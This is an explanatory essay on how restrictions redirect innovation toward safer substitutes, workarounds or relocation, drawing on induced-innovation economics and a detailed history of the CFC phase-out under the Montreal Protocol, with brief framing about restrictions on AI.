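# Where innovation goes when a technology is restricted, and what that means for AI

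## How a restriction changes what researchers and firms work on

Governments can restrict a technology by banning a product, capping its production, refusing public money for research on it, attaching safety conditions to that research, or blocking exports. The people who worked on the technology still have their training, equipment and customers, and they usually put them to another use. That happened after governments phased out ozone-destroying refrigerants, withheld money from embryonic stem cell research, set containment rules for gene splicing, and controlled exports of encryption software and AI chips. Proposed limits on training AI models could likewise shift effort into a safer technology that does the same job, or into getting around the rule.

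A restriction can have four outcomes. A safer substitute meets the same demand with less of the harm that prompted the restriction, as a pump-action spray bottle replaces an aerosol can without using propellant gas. A workaround complies with the wording of the rule but keeps what the rule was meant to prevent. For example, a chemist may change a few atoms of a banned drug to make and sell a compound that the law does not list. Relocation means continuing under another country's rules or with another source of money, like a couple who fly abroad for a fertility treatment that their own country forbids. Finally, people may stop the activity altogether, like a hobbyist who gives up flying a drone once it requires a licence.

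One restriction can produce several of these effects at once. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* surveys attempts to rein in technologies, including drug prohibition. Under prohibition, scientific research on the banned drugs shrank drastically, while criminals kept developing better smuggling methods, new ways to make fentanyl, and designer drugs outside the legal definitions. Sandberg's explanation is that researchers work in the open, for organisations that try to obey the law and depend on funding and prestige, whereas criminal entrepreneurs have already given all that up. Sandberg also finds that bans tend to hold when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when many people want the technology and someone can develop it cheaply in a small room. Sandberg draws these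 patterns from anecdotes, so they don't show how much each condition matters.

### Induced innovation

Economists have a general theory, called induced innovation, of where research effort goes. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of the factors of production (labour, capital and other inputs) "is itself a spur to invention", specifically invention that economises on whatever has become expensive. If wages rise, for example, firms look for machines that save labour. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, traces the idea from Hicks to the present. A restriction has much the same effect as a price rise, because it makes some input expensive or unavailable. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, notes that economists model environmental rules as an extra cost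 that firms try to avoid by innovating.

In the 1960s economists put the idea into equations. Suppose an economy makes its output from labour and one other input, Z, and that research can raise the productivity of either. Faster progress on one means slower progress on the other. Firms choose the mix that makes output grow fastest with the quantities of both inputs held fixed:

R = (1 − s) × g_L + s × g_Z

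R is the growth rate of output, g_L and g_Z are the rates at which technology improves the productivity of labour and of Z, and s is Z's share of national income. If s is 0.3, raising g_Z by one percentage point adds 0.3 points to growth. If s rises to 0.5, the same increase adds 0.5 points, and firms shift research toward Z.

Acemoglu objects that firms in this model maximise this year's growth at fixed quantities, which a real firm has no reason to do because it cares about profit over many years. But if a single firm in the model both chooses and uses its technology, the problem of maximising profit has increasing returns and no well-behaved solution. In 1998 and 1999, Acemoglu and Michael Kiley separately solved this by building models in which one group invents machines and another buys them. Inventors hold a monopoly on what they invent, so they work on whatever will sell best. Economists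 call this newer theory directed technical change.

A restriction then affects inventors' incentives in two ways. Acemoglu (2001), in *Directed Technical Change*, calls these the price effect, which favours technologies for scarce inputs, and the market size effect, which favours technologies for abundant ones. If a government caps production of a refrigerant, for example, each kilogram becomes more expensive, and the price effect makes a compressor that needs half as much more valuable. The market size effect favours equipment that runs on something else, because there is less refrigerant to build compressors for and more customers for the alternatives. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily users swap one input for another. When swapping is easy, inventors abandon the restricted input and improve its substitutes. Otherwise, they work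 on using the restricted input more efficiently, which may disappoint a government that wanted the old technology to decline.

Research is also slow to change direction. In the model in *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023), the technology a field produces depends on its number of scientists raised to the power 1/(1 − δ). Doubling the scientists doubles the technology if δ is 0 and quadruples it if δ is 0.5. Over time this leads to path dependence, because past advances in a field make the next ones easier, so a field with a head start keeps attracting researchers. A restriction has to overcome that head start, but once it has moved enough researchers, the new field may keep them without further help.

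The evidence for induced innovation is fairly good, at least for energy. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices led to more energy-saving inventions. By Dugoua's account of Popp's estimates, a 10 percent price rise leads to about 0.6 percent more such patents at first and about 3.5 percent more in the long run. Other work that Dugoua cites found that clean-car patents increase by 8 to 10 percent when gasoline prices rise by 10 percent. Popp also found that the quality of existing knowledge matters strongly, so a high price can't produce an invention if nobody has done the groundwork.

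It is less clear that a restriction creates innovation that would not otherwise exist in some form. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, extended Hicks's hypothesis to government efficiency standards and tested it on household appliances. Technological change had halved the total capital and operating costs of air conditioning and cut those of water heating by about a fifth, but the overall rate of innovation in these products appeared to be independent of both energy prices and regulation. This finding is consistent with Hicks's hypothesis, which concerned the direction of invention, but it is evidence against the hope that a well-chosen rule will make an industry more inventive overall.

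### Workaround or substitute

According to the theory of induced innovation, firms will try to avoid the cost of a restriction. A workaround avoids that cost as surely as a safer substitute does and is usually cheaper, which raises the question of why a firm would ever choose the substitute.

Imagine a firm with sales of 100 from a product that the government has just banned. For 10 it can develop a workaround that keeps 80 of those sales. If the government later extends the rule to cover the workaround, the firm loses all 80. For 60 it can develop a safer substitute that keeps the full 100 whatever the government does. The substitute therefore earns 100 − 60 = 40. If p is the chance that the government extends the rule, the workaround earns 80(1 − p) − 10 on average. The workaround pays better when

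80(1 − p) − 10 > 40

which means when p is below 0.375.

| Chance that the rule is extended | Expected profit from the workaround | Profit from the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.375 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 40 |

Suppose the firm initially puts p, the probability of an extension, at one in four, so it chooses the workaround. The government then announces a date for a review of all products similar to the banned one, and the firm raises its estimate to one in two. The substitute is now better by 10, although the cost of developing it has not changed. The threat of tightening changes the firm's choice only if it is credible, because p is the firm's own estimate, and a review that nobody expects to happen would leave it unchanged.

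Some manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying refrigerants and propellants, began research on substitutes in the late 1970s. Dugoua reports that they stopped around 1981, when they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign that regulation was coming. Expecting regulation can have the opposite effect, and Dugoua argues that the signing of an international agreement is enough to change firms' expectations, provided they think it will be binding.

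The threshold of 0.375 comes from made-up numbers, but the example shows how policy can move it. If the government pays 20 of the substitute's development cost, the substitute earns 60 and the workaround is the better choice only when p is below 0.125. If the government acts so slowly that the firm makes half its workaround sales before any extension takes effect, the threshold rises to 0.75. If a regulator takes years to close each loophole, firms may therefore develop only workarounds, even though the regulator eventually closes every one.

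Tightening can also backfire. Suppose the firm can move abroad for 20, beyond the government's reach, and keep 70 of its sales with the old product. That earns 50, which beats the substitute at any value of p. The workaround beats moving only when p is below 0.25, so a firm that comes to think an extension is likely leaves and never builds the safer substitute. The threat works as intended only if firms can't escape it by moving. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, restricted trade with countries outside it for this reason. If the firm can't escape and the substitute would cost more than 100, it does best to give up the product when it thinks an extension is nearly certain.

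These calculations leave out the harm that prompted the ban. The firm ranks its options by profit, so if p is zero it will be willing to earn 70 from something just as dangerous as before. Acemoglu's 2023 paper treats this as a general fault of markets, in which inventors put too much effort into harmful technologies when nobody pays for the damage. His leading example is fossil fuel. High markups also distort the choice by drawing effort toward products with the highest margins.

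### Differential technological development

Some writers want to use restrictions to influence the order in which technologies arrive, as well as to stop particular harms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development. *Existential Risks* (2002) argues that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfectly enforced ban is good enough for some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little illegal production does little damage, but a single breach could destroy humanity if the technology were tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. Bostrom thinks people can still affect the rate and perhaps the sequence of development, so they should try to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed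 by other technologies". In biotechnology, this means developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear first, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Sandberg uses a historical thought experiment to show that the order in which technologies arrive matters. People could in principle have invented vaccines before they crossed oceans. Both technologies would still have arrived, but the New World might have escaped its massive pandemics.

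Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, compares bans to the locks on a house, which are well worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Bostrom is perhaps too quick to dismiss them. Nielsen adds that a technology's commercial potential can change. For example, public opposition to nuclear power plausibly made some kinds of reactor so expensive to develop that nobody developed them, even though no law prohibited them.

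*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) sorts technologies by their effect on risk. Risk-increasing technologies cause harm, either gradually or by making a catastrophe possible. There are three kinds of risk-reducing technology. As Sandbrink and colleagues define them in their summary, a safety technology modifies the risky one, a defensive technology lowers the risk without modifying it, and a substitute technology achieves similar benefits with less risk. Carbon capture on a coal plant is a safety technology, a vaccine against an engineered virus would be defensive, and solar power is a substitute. The boundaries are somewhat blurred. Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the basic car alone, but they could as easily be called modifications of the car. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames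 the approach but keeps the categories.

A "safer substitute", as used above, is what Sandbrink and colleagues call a low-risk substitute technology. They have no separate category for a workaround, which is a risk-increasing technology under a new description. A ban that leads to a safer substitute achieves both halves of Bostrom's programme, delaying the dangerous technology and advancing the better one, while a ban that leads to a workaround may achieve neither.

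Substitutes also tend to get cheaper as people buy them. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels has dropped by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, five doublings bring the price down to about a third. Not every product has a learning curve like this, but if a substitute does, a restriction that sends early customers to it may make the next round of tightening easier.

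### Safer according to whom

Here, "safer" means safer in the view of the government that imposes the restriction. Sometimes almost everyone shares that view, as with protecting the ozone layer. But when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, it was worried about criminals and national security, so it considered a product safer if its agencies could break the encryption. A bank would have considered that product less safe. The objection to using embryonic stem cells was that it involved destroying human embryos, so a substitute that spared the embryo counted as better, whether or not it carried less medical risk. Rules on recombinant DNA addressed the risk that organisms might escape from a laboratory. Controls on AI chips are meant to keep computing power from a rival state, which doesn't feel safer as a result.

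Even people who share a goal disagree about which technologies serve it. Nielsen's examples include Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against long-range missiles. Many analysts argued that such a shield, though it looks purely defensive, makes a country more tempted to strike first because it has less to fear from retaliation. In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

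Governments and engineers can also be wrong about which substitutes are safe. In 1928, manufacturers introduced CFCs as a safe replacement for refrigerants that were toxic or flammable. CFCs did avoid those hazards, but nobody was then considering their effect on the ozone layer. This is usually called regrettable substitution, and because of it, any judgment that a substitute is safer may have to be revised.

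### What would have happened anyway

The effect of a restriction is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, the counterfactual, which nobody can observe directly. If patents on a substitute triple after a ban, some of the increase may have other causes. The economy may have grown, patent offices may have started granting patents more readily, or a discovery elsewhere may have made the substitute easier to develop.

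The standard way to estimate a restriction's effect is difference-in-differences. Researchers find a similar field that the restriction did not affect and use its change over the same years to estimate the change that would have happened anyway. If patents on the substitute rose from 10 to 30 a year while patents in the comparison field rose from 10 to 20, the estimated effect is (30 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 10 patents a year. Comparing the substitute's patents before and after the restriction would give 20, double that estimate.

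In Dugoua's study of CFC substitutes, the estimated increase in patenting depends heavily on the method. Dugoua counted US patents that mention any of 14 candidate molecules. A simple before-and-after comparison gives a rise of 551 percent after the 1987 treaty, or almost 30 extra patents a year for the average molecule. The estimate falls to about 400 percent when the molecules are compared with a set of hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. Part of that drop may reflect the shorter period of the second comparison, which stops in 1992. A third method, synthetic control, compares the CFC substitutes with a weighted blend of other chemicals chosen to resemble them before the treaty, and gives about 135 percent. All three estimates show a large increase, but the largest is about four times the smallest, so a single figure can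 mislead if it is quoted without its method.

Difference-in-differences assumes that the two fields would have moved in parallel without the restriction, and that the restriction doesn't affect the comparison field. The second assumption is a real concern with restrictions on research, because displaced researchers may move into the comparison field. If a ban drives 10 scientists out of one field of 50 and into a comparison field of 50, the first field loses 10 scientists, but the estimate is (40 − 50) − (60 − 50) = −20. The method counts each displaced scientist twice, once as a loss to the first field and once as a gain to the second. Dugoua checked for overlap between the fields and found that 75 percent of the organisations with patents on CFC substitutes had never patented anything on the comparison chemicals.

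Patent counts also include workarounds, and using a comparison group doesn't separate them from substitutes. Dugoua could treat the patents as a sign of work on substitutes because scientists and industry experts had already identified the candidate molecules. Where no such list exists, someone has to read the patents and judge what the inventions are for.

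## The phase-out of CFCs

CFCs are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn, poison people or corrode pipes, and they were cheap to produce. Manufacturers first sold them as refrigerants and later put them into air conditioners, insulating foam, spray cans and solvents for cleaning microchips.

CFCs are harmful because they are so stable. A more reactive gas would break down near the ground, but CFCs last for decades, long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom loose, and the chlorine attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the ground from most of that light:

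Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of these reactions unchanged and then attacks another ozone molecule, so a single atom can destroy thousands. When the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs could break down ozone, they had only a theory. But it was clear that a thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer and cataracts, and would probably make farms and fisheries less productive.

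### What the Montreal Protocol required

In September 1987 governments, mainly of high-income countries, agreed in Montreal to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998. They had considered a complete ban, but diplomats could not get it through against industry lobbying. Amendments negotiated in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 turned the 50 percent cut into a full phase-out and added other ozone-depleting chemicals. Developing countries had until 2010. Dugoua calculates from UN data that production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade of the original agreement.

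Members of the treaty also restricted trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, with countries that had not joined. They threatened to ban imports of anything those countries made using CFCs, which could include a circuit board that contained no CFCs but had been washed in one at the factory. A country that stayed out would therefore lose export customers. Every country eventually joined.

### Research on substitutes after 1987

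Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, wrote afterwards that the protocol was moving industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier. Dugoua points out that he supported this only with articles from the *New York Times* and *Chemical and Engineering News*. Her study, published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025, is the first to test the claim with numbers. The following figures come from the working paper, which is dated three days before the journal accepted the study in June 2023.

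Chemists in 1987 already knew roughly where to look for substitutes. A replacement had to evaporate and condense much as a CFC does, which meant a similar molecule with fewer chlorine atoms. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22 (a hydrochlorofluorocarbon), and replacing both gives HFC-32 (a hydrofluorocarbon).

Dugoua took 12 such candidates from a December 1988 report on how they would behave in the atmosphere, and added two that histories of the period mention as possible ingredients for foam. She then searched US patents and scientific articles for every name that chemists use for each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 other names), and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Because the 1988 list was drawn up after the treaty, it may favour molecules that firms had already begun to pursue, which would exaggerate the increase somewhat, but few other molecules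 were chemically suitable.

The comparison group consists of 28 hazardous air pollutants whose patent counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. In simplified form, Dugoua's model is

N = molecule + year + β × T + topics + error

N is the number of patents that mention a given molecule in a given year. The molecule term is that molecule's usual level, and the year term captures anything that affected all the molecules that year, such as a recession. T is 1 for a CFC substitute after 1987 and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of the treaty. The topics term comes from an algorithm that sorts the documents' vocabulary into 20 themes, such as polymers and catalysts. It controls for the possibility that patents mentioned the substitutes more often only because an industry that used them was growing.

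The estimate of β is about 21 extra patents a year for each molecule from 1988 to 1992. The average molecule had appeared in 5.4 patents a year before the treaty, which gives the figure of about 400 percent. Leaving out the topics term barely changes the estimate. Articles rose by about 13 a year per molecule, from an average of 2.2. Dugoua gives this increase as 500 percent in her introduction and 576 percent in her results, and the second figure matches the averages.

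Multiplying 21 extra patents per molecule by 14 molecules gives 294 a year, which is too high because many patents mention several of the molecules and the model counts them once for each. It includes 3,270 patents as 5,999 observations, or 1.8 per patent. Dugoua's synthetic control avoids this by treating all 14 molecules as one and counting each patent once. It gives an increase of 135 percent, or 84 extra patents a year, and for articles an increase of about 180 percent, or 49 a year. Dividing 294 by 1.8 gives about 160, still nearly twice 84, so the choice of comparison chemicals must also matter. The lower estimate is safer to quote, and it still means that patenting more than doubled.

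A 135 percent rise in patents also fits what economists have found for energy prices. A 1983 study estimated that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 percent. If patents rose by 135 percent in response to that increase, each 1 percent increase in price produced between 0.14 and 0.27 percent more patents. That range lies between Popp's short-run and long-run estimates for energy prices.

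Private firms filed about 96 percent of the patents on CFC substitutes after 1987. Dugoua counts 566 of these firms, 87 percent of which had never patented anything on the substitutes before. The other 13 percent filed 57 percent of the patents, with DuPont and Allied, two American chemical companies, far ahead of the rest. Firms with more patents on CFCs also tended to have more on the substitutes. Experience with making one kind of fluorine compound helps a company make another, so the companies the treaty hurt most were also well placed to profit from it.

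### Whether the substitutes already existed

A common account of the Montreal Protocol is that governments could agree to restrict CFCs because industry already had substitutes, rather than the restrictions prompting industry to develop them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, and the *New York Times* stated in 2002 that substitutes had been readily available. If they were right, the treaty would have sped up the sale of existing products and done little to encourage research.

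This is partly true. Patents on HCFCs and HFCs go back to the 1930s, and by 1987 firms were producing HCFC-22 on a large scale and HCFC-142b on a small one. Companies could also make large cuts without any new chemical, by recycling CFCs or wasting less of them.

However, neither molecule could replace CFCs in most of their uses. HCFC-22 was too toxic for many of them, and HCFC-142b behaved too differently from existing refrigerants to work in unmodified equipment. The most promising candidates were HFC-134a, HCFC-141b and HCFC-123, but firms had no commercial experience with any of them. They had to find affordable ways to make them, test their toxicity, and learn how they behaved in millions of machines designed for CFCs. Patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year by the end of the decade.

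A more suspicious version, that firms had solved these problems during the 1970s and kept the answers secret, doesn't fit the monthly counts of patent applications that Dugoua used to test it. Several companies were working on the same few molecules, so once the treaty had created a market, any firm with a finished invention had to patent it before a competitor did. If firms had been hiding inventions, applications should have jumped within months of the signing and then dropped back. Instead, they climbed gradually, both at firms with earlier patents on the substitutes and at newcomers.

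This is good evidence against a large hidden stock of finished inventions, but it does not rule out a smaller head start. In the weeks after Montreal, DuPont and Allied filed a few patents that other inventors later cited heavily, and Dugoua accepts that the two companies were probably ahead on some technologies. The test would also miss know-how that firms had kept from their abandoned programmes but could not yet patent. Such know-how would have sped up the later research, but the gradual climb would look the same.

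Another difficulty is that scientific knowledge and public awareness of ozone loss also grew around the time of the treaty. Scientists had reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and in March 1988, six months after the signing, they established that CFCs were the cause. Pictures of the ozone hole became famous. To see whether pressure from consumers explains the patents, Dugoua looked separately at six molecules that the public never encounters, used in applications such as industrial chillers and precision cleaning. Patenting on almost all of these also rose sharply after 1987.

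That makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation, but the news from Antarctica could also have led chemical companies to expect governments to act against CFCs with or without a treaty. Comparing the substitutes with air pollutants doesn't remove this effect, because the news was about ozone and the pollutants have nothing to do with ozone. Dugoua says that her estimate covers the signing, the ratifications, the later amendments and the national laws together. It is therefore best read as the effect of everything governments did about CFCs after 1987, plus some unknown contribution from the science.

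The history of the negotiations gives some reason to credit the treaty itself. Benedick says the result was in doubt until the last minute. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his own administration and approved the agreement. Britain, the strongest European opponent, had just given up the presidency of the European Community, which left Germany, Denmark and Belgium leading the European side. None of this depended on how research on substitutes was going. Benedick had an interest in telling the story as a diplomatic triumph, but patent counts were flat until 1987, which supports his view that industry wasn't preparing for a treaty.

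### The aerosol ban of 1978

The United States had already restricted CFCs once, in 1977, when Congress banned their use in aerosol sprays from the following year. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries did the same. Some companies, worried about their public image, moved early. They replaced spray cans with pumps, or spray deodorants with roll-ons. These changes reduced the harm at almost no cost and required little invention.

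Patents and articles on Dugoua's 14 molecules stayed low throughout these years. These counts are not a full test of the aerosol ban's effect, because the molecules were candidates for foams, refrigeration and solvents, and the counts would not have included a better spray pump. Still, the ban clearly gave chemical companies no reason to work on the harder uses. A refrigerator maker could go on buying CFCs as before, and at a lower price if spray-can manufacturers had stopped buying them.

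The Montreal Protocol's first target was modest too, and firms could meet much of it by recycling and reducing waste. The difference was that it limited total production, so every user of CFCs faced a shrinking supply. It also had a timetable and trade measures that made it costly to ignore. Firms that could make the first cuts by fixing leaks still had to plan for the next ones.

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed freezing the remaining uses of CFCs, but industry blocked the proposal. The earlier ban on CFCs in aerosols had not made a freeze any cheaper.

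### How one cut made the next one cheaper

Economists have tended to be pessimistic about environmental treaties. In a model that Scott Barrett published in 1994, each country pays for its own pollution cuts while every country benefits, so each would rather let others make the cuts. Large agreements last only when cuts are cheap, and in that case countries would have made most of them anyway. Barrett's model became a standard explanation of the Montreal Protocol, which on this view succeeded because it required little of its members.

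Dugoua accepts that the Montreal Protocol required little in 1987, but she objects that the model treats the cost of cutting pollution as fixed. If firms learn by complying, each round of cuts lowers the cost of the next, and countries can later agree to targets they had rejected as too expensive. She calls this ratcheting up.

A small example shows how the ratchet works. Suppose that countries value each percentage point cut from CFC use at b, and that the q-th point costs c × q, so that the first cuts are cheap and the last are expensive. Countries go on cutting until the next point costs more than it is worth, which happens at

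q = b / c

If b is 50 and c is 1, the countries agree to cut CFC use by 50 percent. If firms learn enough in meeting this target to halve c, the same countries, with the same priorities, will accept a cut of 100 percent at the next meeting.

| What changes after the first treaty | b | c | Cut that countries accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 1 | 50% |
| Firms learn a little | 50 | 0.8 | 62.5% |
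| Firms learn a lot | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Scientists find that the harm is twice as bad | 100 | 1 | 100% |

The first row of the table shows what happens if firms don't believe in the target. They do no research, c stays at 1, and the next conference reaches the same result as the last. This is why Dugoua stresses that the treaty was binding. An enforced target starts the process even if it is weak, while an ambitious one that nobody expects to meet may not.

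The last row is a problem for her argument. Evidence about the Antarctic ozone hole became much stronger between 1987 and 1990, so the value of each cut rose at about the same time as its cost fell. Either change could have produced the London and Copenhagen amendments. Dugoua shows that research increased and that the targets then became stricter, but she doesn't measure how much the cost of replacing CFCs fell or how much that fall influenced the negotiators. The ratchet probably explains part of the sequence, but working out how much would require a year-by-year record of what governments and firms thought the cuts would cost.

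### From CFCs to HCFCs, HFCs and HFOs

The substitutes brought problems of their own, which led governments to restrict each family in turn.

| Family | Effect on ozone | Other main concern | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Strong | Very strong greenhouse gases | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| HCFCs | Weaker | Strong greenhouse gases | Copenhagen amendment, 1992 |
| HFCs | Almost none | Strong greenhouse gases | Kigali Amendment, 2016 |
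| HFOs | Almost none | Many break down into a long-lasting acid | In dispute |

HCFCs still contain chlorine, but their hydrogen lets them react with other chemicals in the lower atmosphere, so most of an HCFC breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. Governments treated HCFCs as a stopgap and soon scheduled them for phase-out as well. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but they trap heat very effectively. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, which became the usual refrigerant in car air conditioners, warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

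The harm from HFCs, which people often give as an example of regrettable substitution, was less of a surprise than the harm from CFCs. Scientists knew that HFCs were greenhouse gases while industry was still adopting them, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change listed them, but the Montreal Protocol had no authority over chemicals that didn't damage ozone. HFCs were also an improvement for both the ozone layer and the climate, because the CFCs they replaced damage ozone and are even stronger greenhouse gases. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the Montreal Protocol has greatly reduced the warming caused by ozone-depleting substances. HFCs became a serious climate problem because the number of air conditioners and refrigerators grew.

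Governments gave the protocol that authority in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to phase HFCs down in steps, though not to zero. The WMO, the UN's weather and climate agency, counts 164 parties that have ratified it. Scientists estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their initial targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

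The chemical industry has responded to Kigali largely with hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs). HFOs break down quickly because they have a double bond between two carbon atoms, which reacts easily with other chemicals in the air. HFO-1234yf, the replacement for HFC-134a in new cars, lasts about two weeks in the atmosphere, compared with about 14 years for HFC-134a, so it warms the climate very little. However, nearly every molecule turns into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain washes into rivers, soil and eventually drinking water. HFC-134a also produces TFA, but from at most about a fifth of its molecules.

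No known process in nature breaks TFA down at a useful rate, and ordinary water treatment doesn't remove it. Scientists who advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol have judged the risk from present concentrations to be minimal, because they are far below the levels that harmed plants and animals in tests. Critics answer that a chemical which only accumulates will eventually pass any threshold, and that by then nobody will be able to remove it. In 2025 German authorities proposed that the European Union classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, based on animal studies. Many HFOs also fall within a broad restriction on "forever chemicals" that five European countries proposed in 2023. It is hard to say how much TFA such rules would prevent, because some pesticides and medicines also break down into it.

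The main alternatives to HFOs in refrigeration are carbon dioxide, propane and ammonia. Carbon dioxide needs equipment that can withstand high pressure, propane is flammable, and ammonia is toxic. These are the kinds of refrigerant that CFCs replaced. They are still hazardous, but returning to them is less risky than it sounds because engineers are now much better at building sealed systems that need little refrigerant.

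### Removing the need for a solvent

Electronics manufacturers found a way out of this sequence. Before soldering components to a circuit board, a factory applies flux, which cleans the metal so that the solder sticks. Traditional fluxes left a residue that could corrode the board, so factories washed it off, usually with CFC-113.

One option after 1987 was to wash the boards in something else. The US Environmental Protection Agency's list of proposed substitutes for cleaning electronics includes HCFC-225cb, one of the 14 molecules in Dugoua's study. Some manufacturers instead removed the need for washing by developing fluxes with very little solid material, which leave a thin, harmless residue that can stay on the board. Engineers call this no-clean soldering. The change was difficult because a weaker flux leaves less room for error in soldering, and because customers such as the US military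 had written specifications that assumed a wash with CFCs. Once it worked, the factory no longer had to pay for solvent, washing machines or waste disposal.

No-clean soldering carries little risk of regrettable substitution, because it doesn't replace the old solvent with a new one. Dugoua counts patents that mention any of 14 candidate molecules. The inventor of a no-clean flux has no reason to mention them in a patent, so her study would miss that patent. Her figures measure research on chemical replacements, and the total amount of research that followed the Montreal Protocol was presumably larger.

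### Unreported production of CFC-11

Some manufacturers broke the rules outright. CFC-11 was the standard gas for blowing insulating foam, and countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006. In 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that someone was making it again.

Their measurements came from monitoring stations far from any factory. Even without new production, CFC-11 leaks out of old foam and equipment, which held about 1.4 million tonnes of it in 2008. As this store runs down, the leaks should shrink and the concentration in the air should fall faster. Instead, the concentration fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and then at only half that rate. The team calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, with a margin of error of 5,000, from 54,000 to 67,000.

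Changes in high-altitude winds can also slow the decline, by altering how quickly CFC-11 reaches the part of the atmosphere where it breaks down. Using detailed atmospheric models, Montzka and colleagues found that winds might explain up to half of the apparent increase. Two other observations pointed to a real source. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50 percent, which happens when a gas enters the air in the north faster than it can spread south. Also, air from eastern Asia carries several industrial gases to the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii every autumn. The levels of these gases rise and fall together, and from 2013 the level of CFC-11 rose and fell with them.

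The extra gas could have come from old foam leaking faster, for example as builders demolished insulated buildings. Rough arithmetic shows why the team thought this improbable. In 2008, emissions of 54,000 tonnes were about 4 percent of the store. Without new production, the store would have shrunk to around 950,000 tonnes by 2016, and that year's emissions of 67,000 tonnes would have been 7 percent of it. Nothing known about foam explains why it would leak that much faster. Demolition should also have raised emissions in rich countries first, since they had used the most CFC-11 in the 1970s, but US emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that the likely source was unreported new production.

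*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) then traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 whenever polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts eastern China's increase at about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries, but much of the world has no station close enough to detect such emissions.

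The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile sent investigators to China and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by makers of insulating foam, as it recalls in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Many of these firms were in Hebei and Shandong, the provinces that the atmospheric study had also singled out. CFC-11 was cheap and made good foam. Developing countries also had to freeze their use of HCFCs, the legal substitute, in 2013, just as the illegal production took off. The freeze may have made HCFCs harder to get and so helped to bring back CFC-11.

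The violations didn't last. China's government stepped up inspections in late 2018 and 2019, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had dropped to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase. Annual emissions from eastern China fell by about 10,000 tonnes, to roughly 5,000. The publicity and the inspections probably helped. But emissions of a raw material for CFC-11 had started to fall in the region a year or two before emissions of CFC-11 itself, so some producers may have stopped before anyone outside knew about them.

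The damage was small but will last a long time, because most of the illegal CFC-11 went into foam, which releases it slowly. The violations added an estimated 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the world's store of CFC-11. If production has stopped, the extra chlorine should stay below 2.5 percent of the total in the atmosphere. This supports Bostrom's view that an imperfectly enforced ban is good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals. But the violations went on for about five years before anyone published evidence of them, and a delay that long would be much more serious for a technology that could do its harm in a day.

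### Emissions that the treaty still allows

According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if current policies remain in place.

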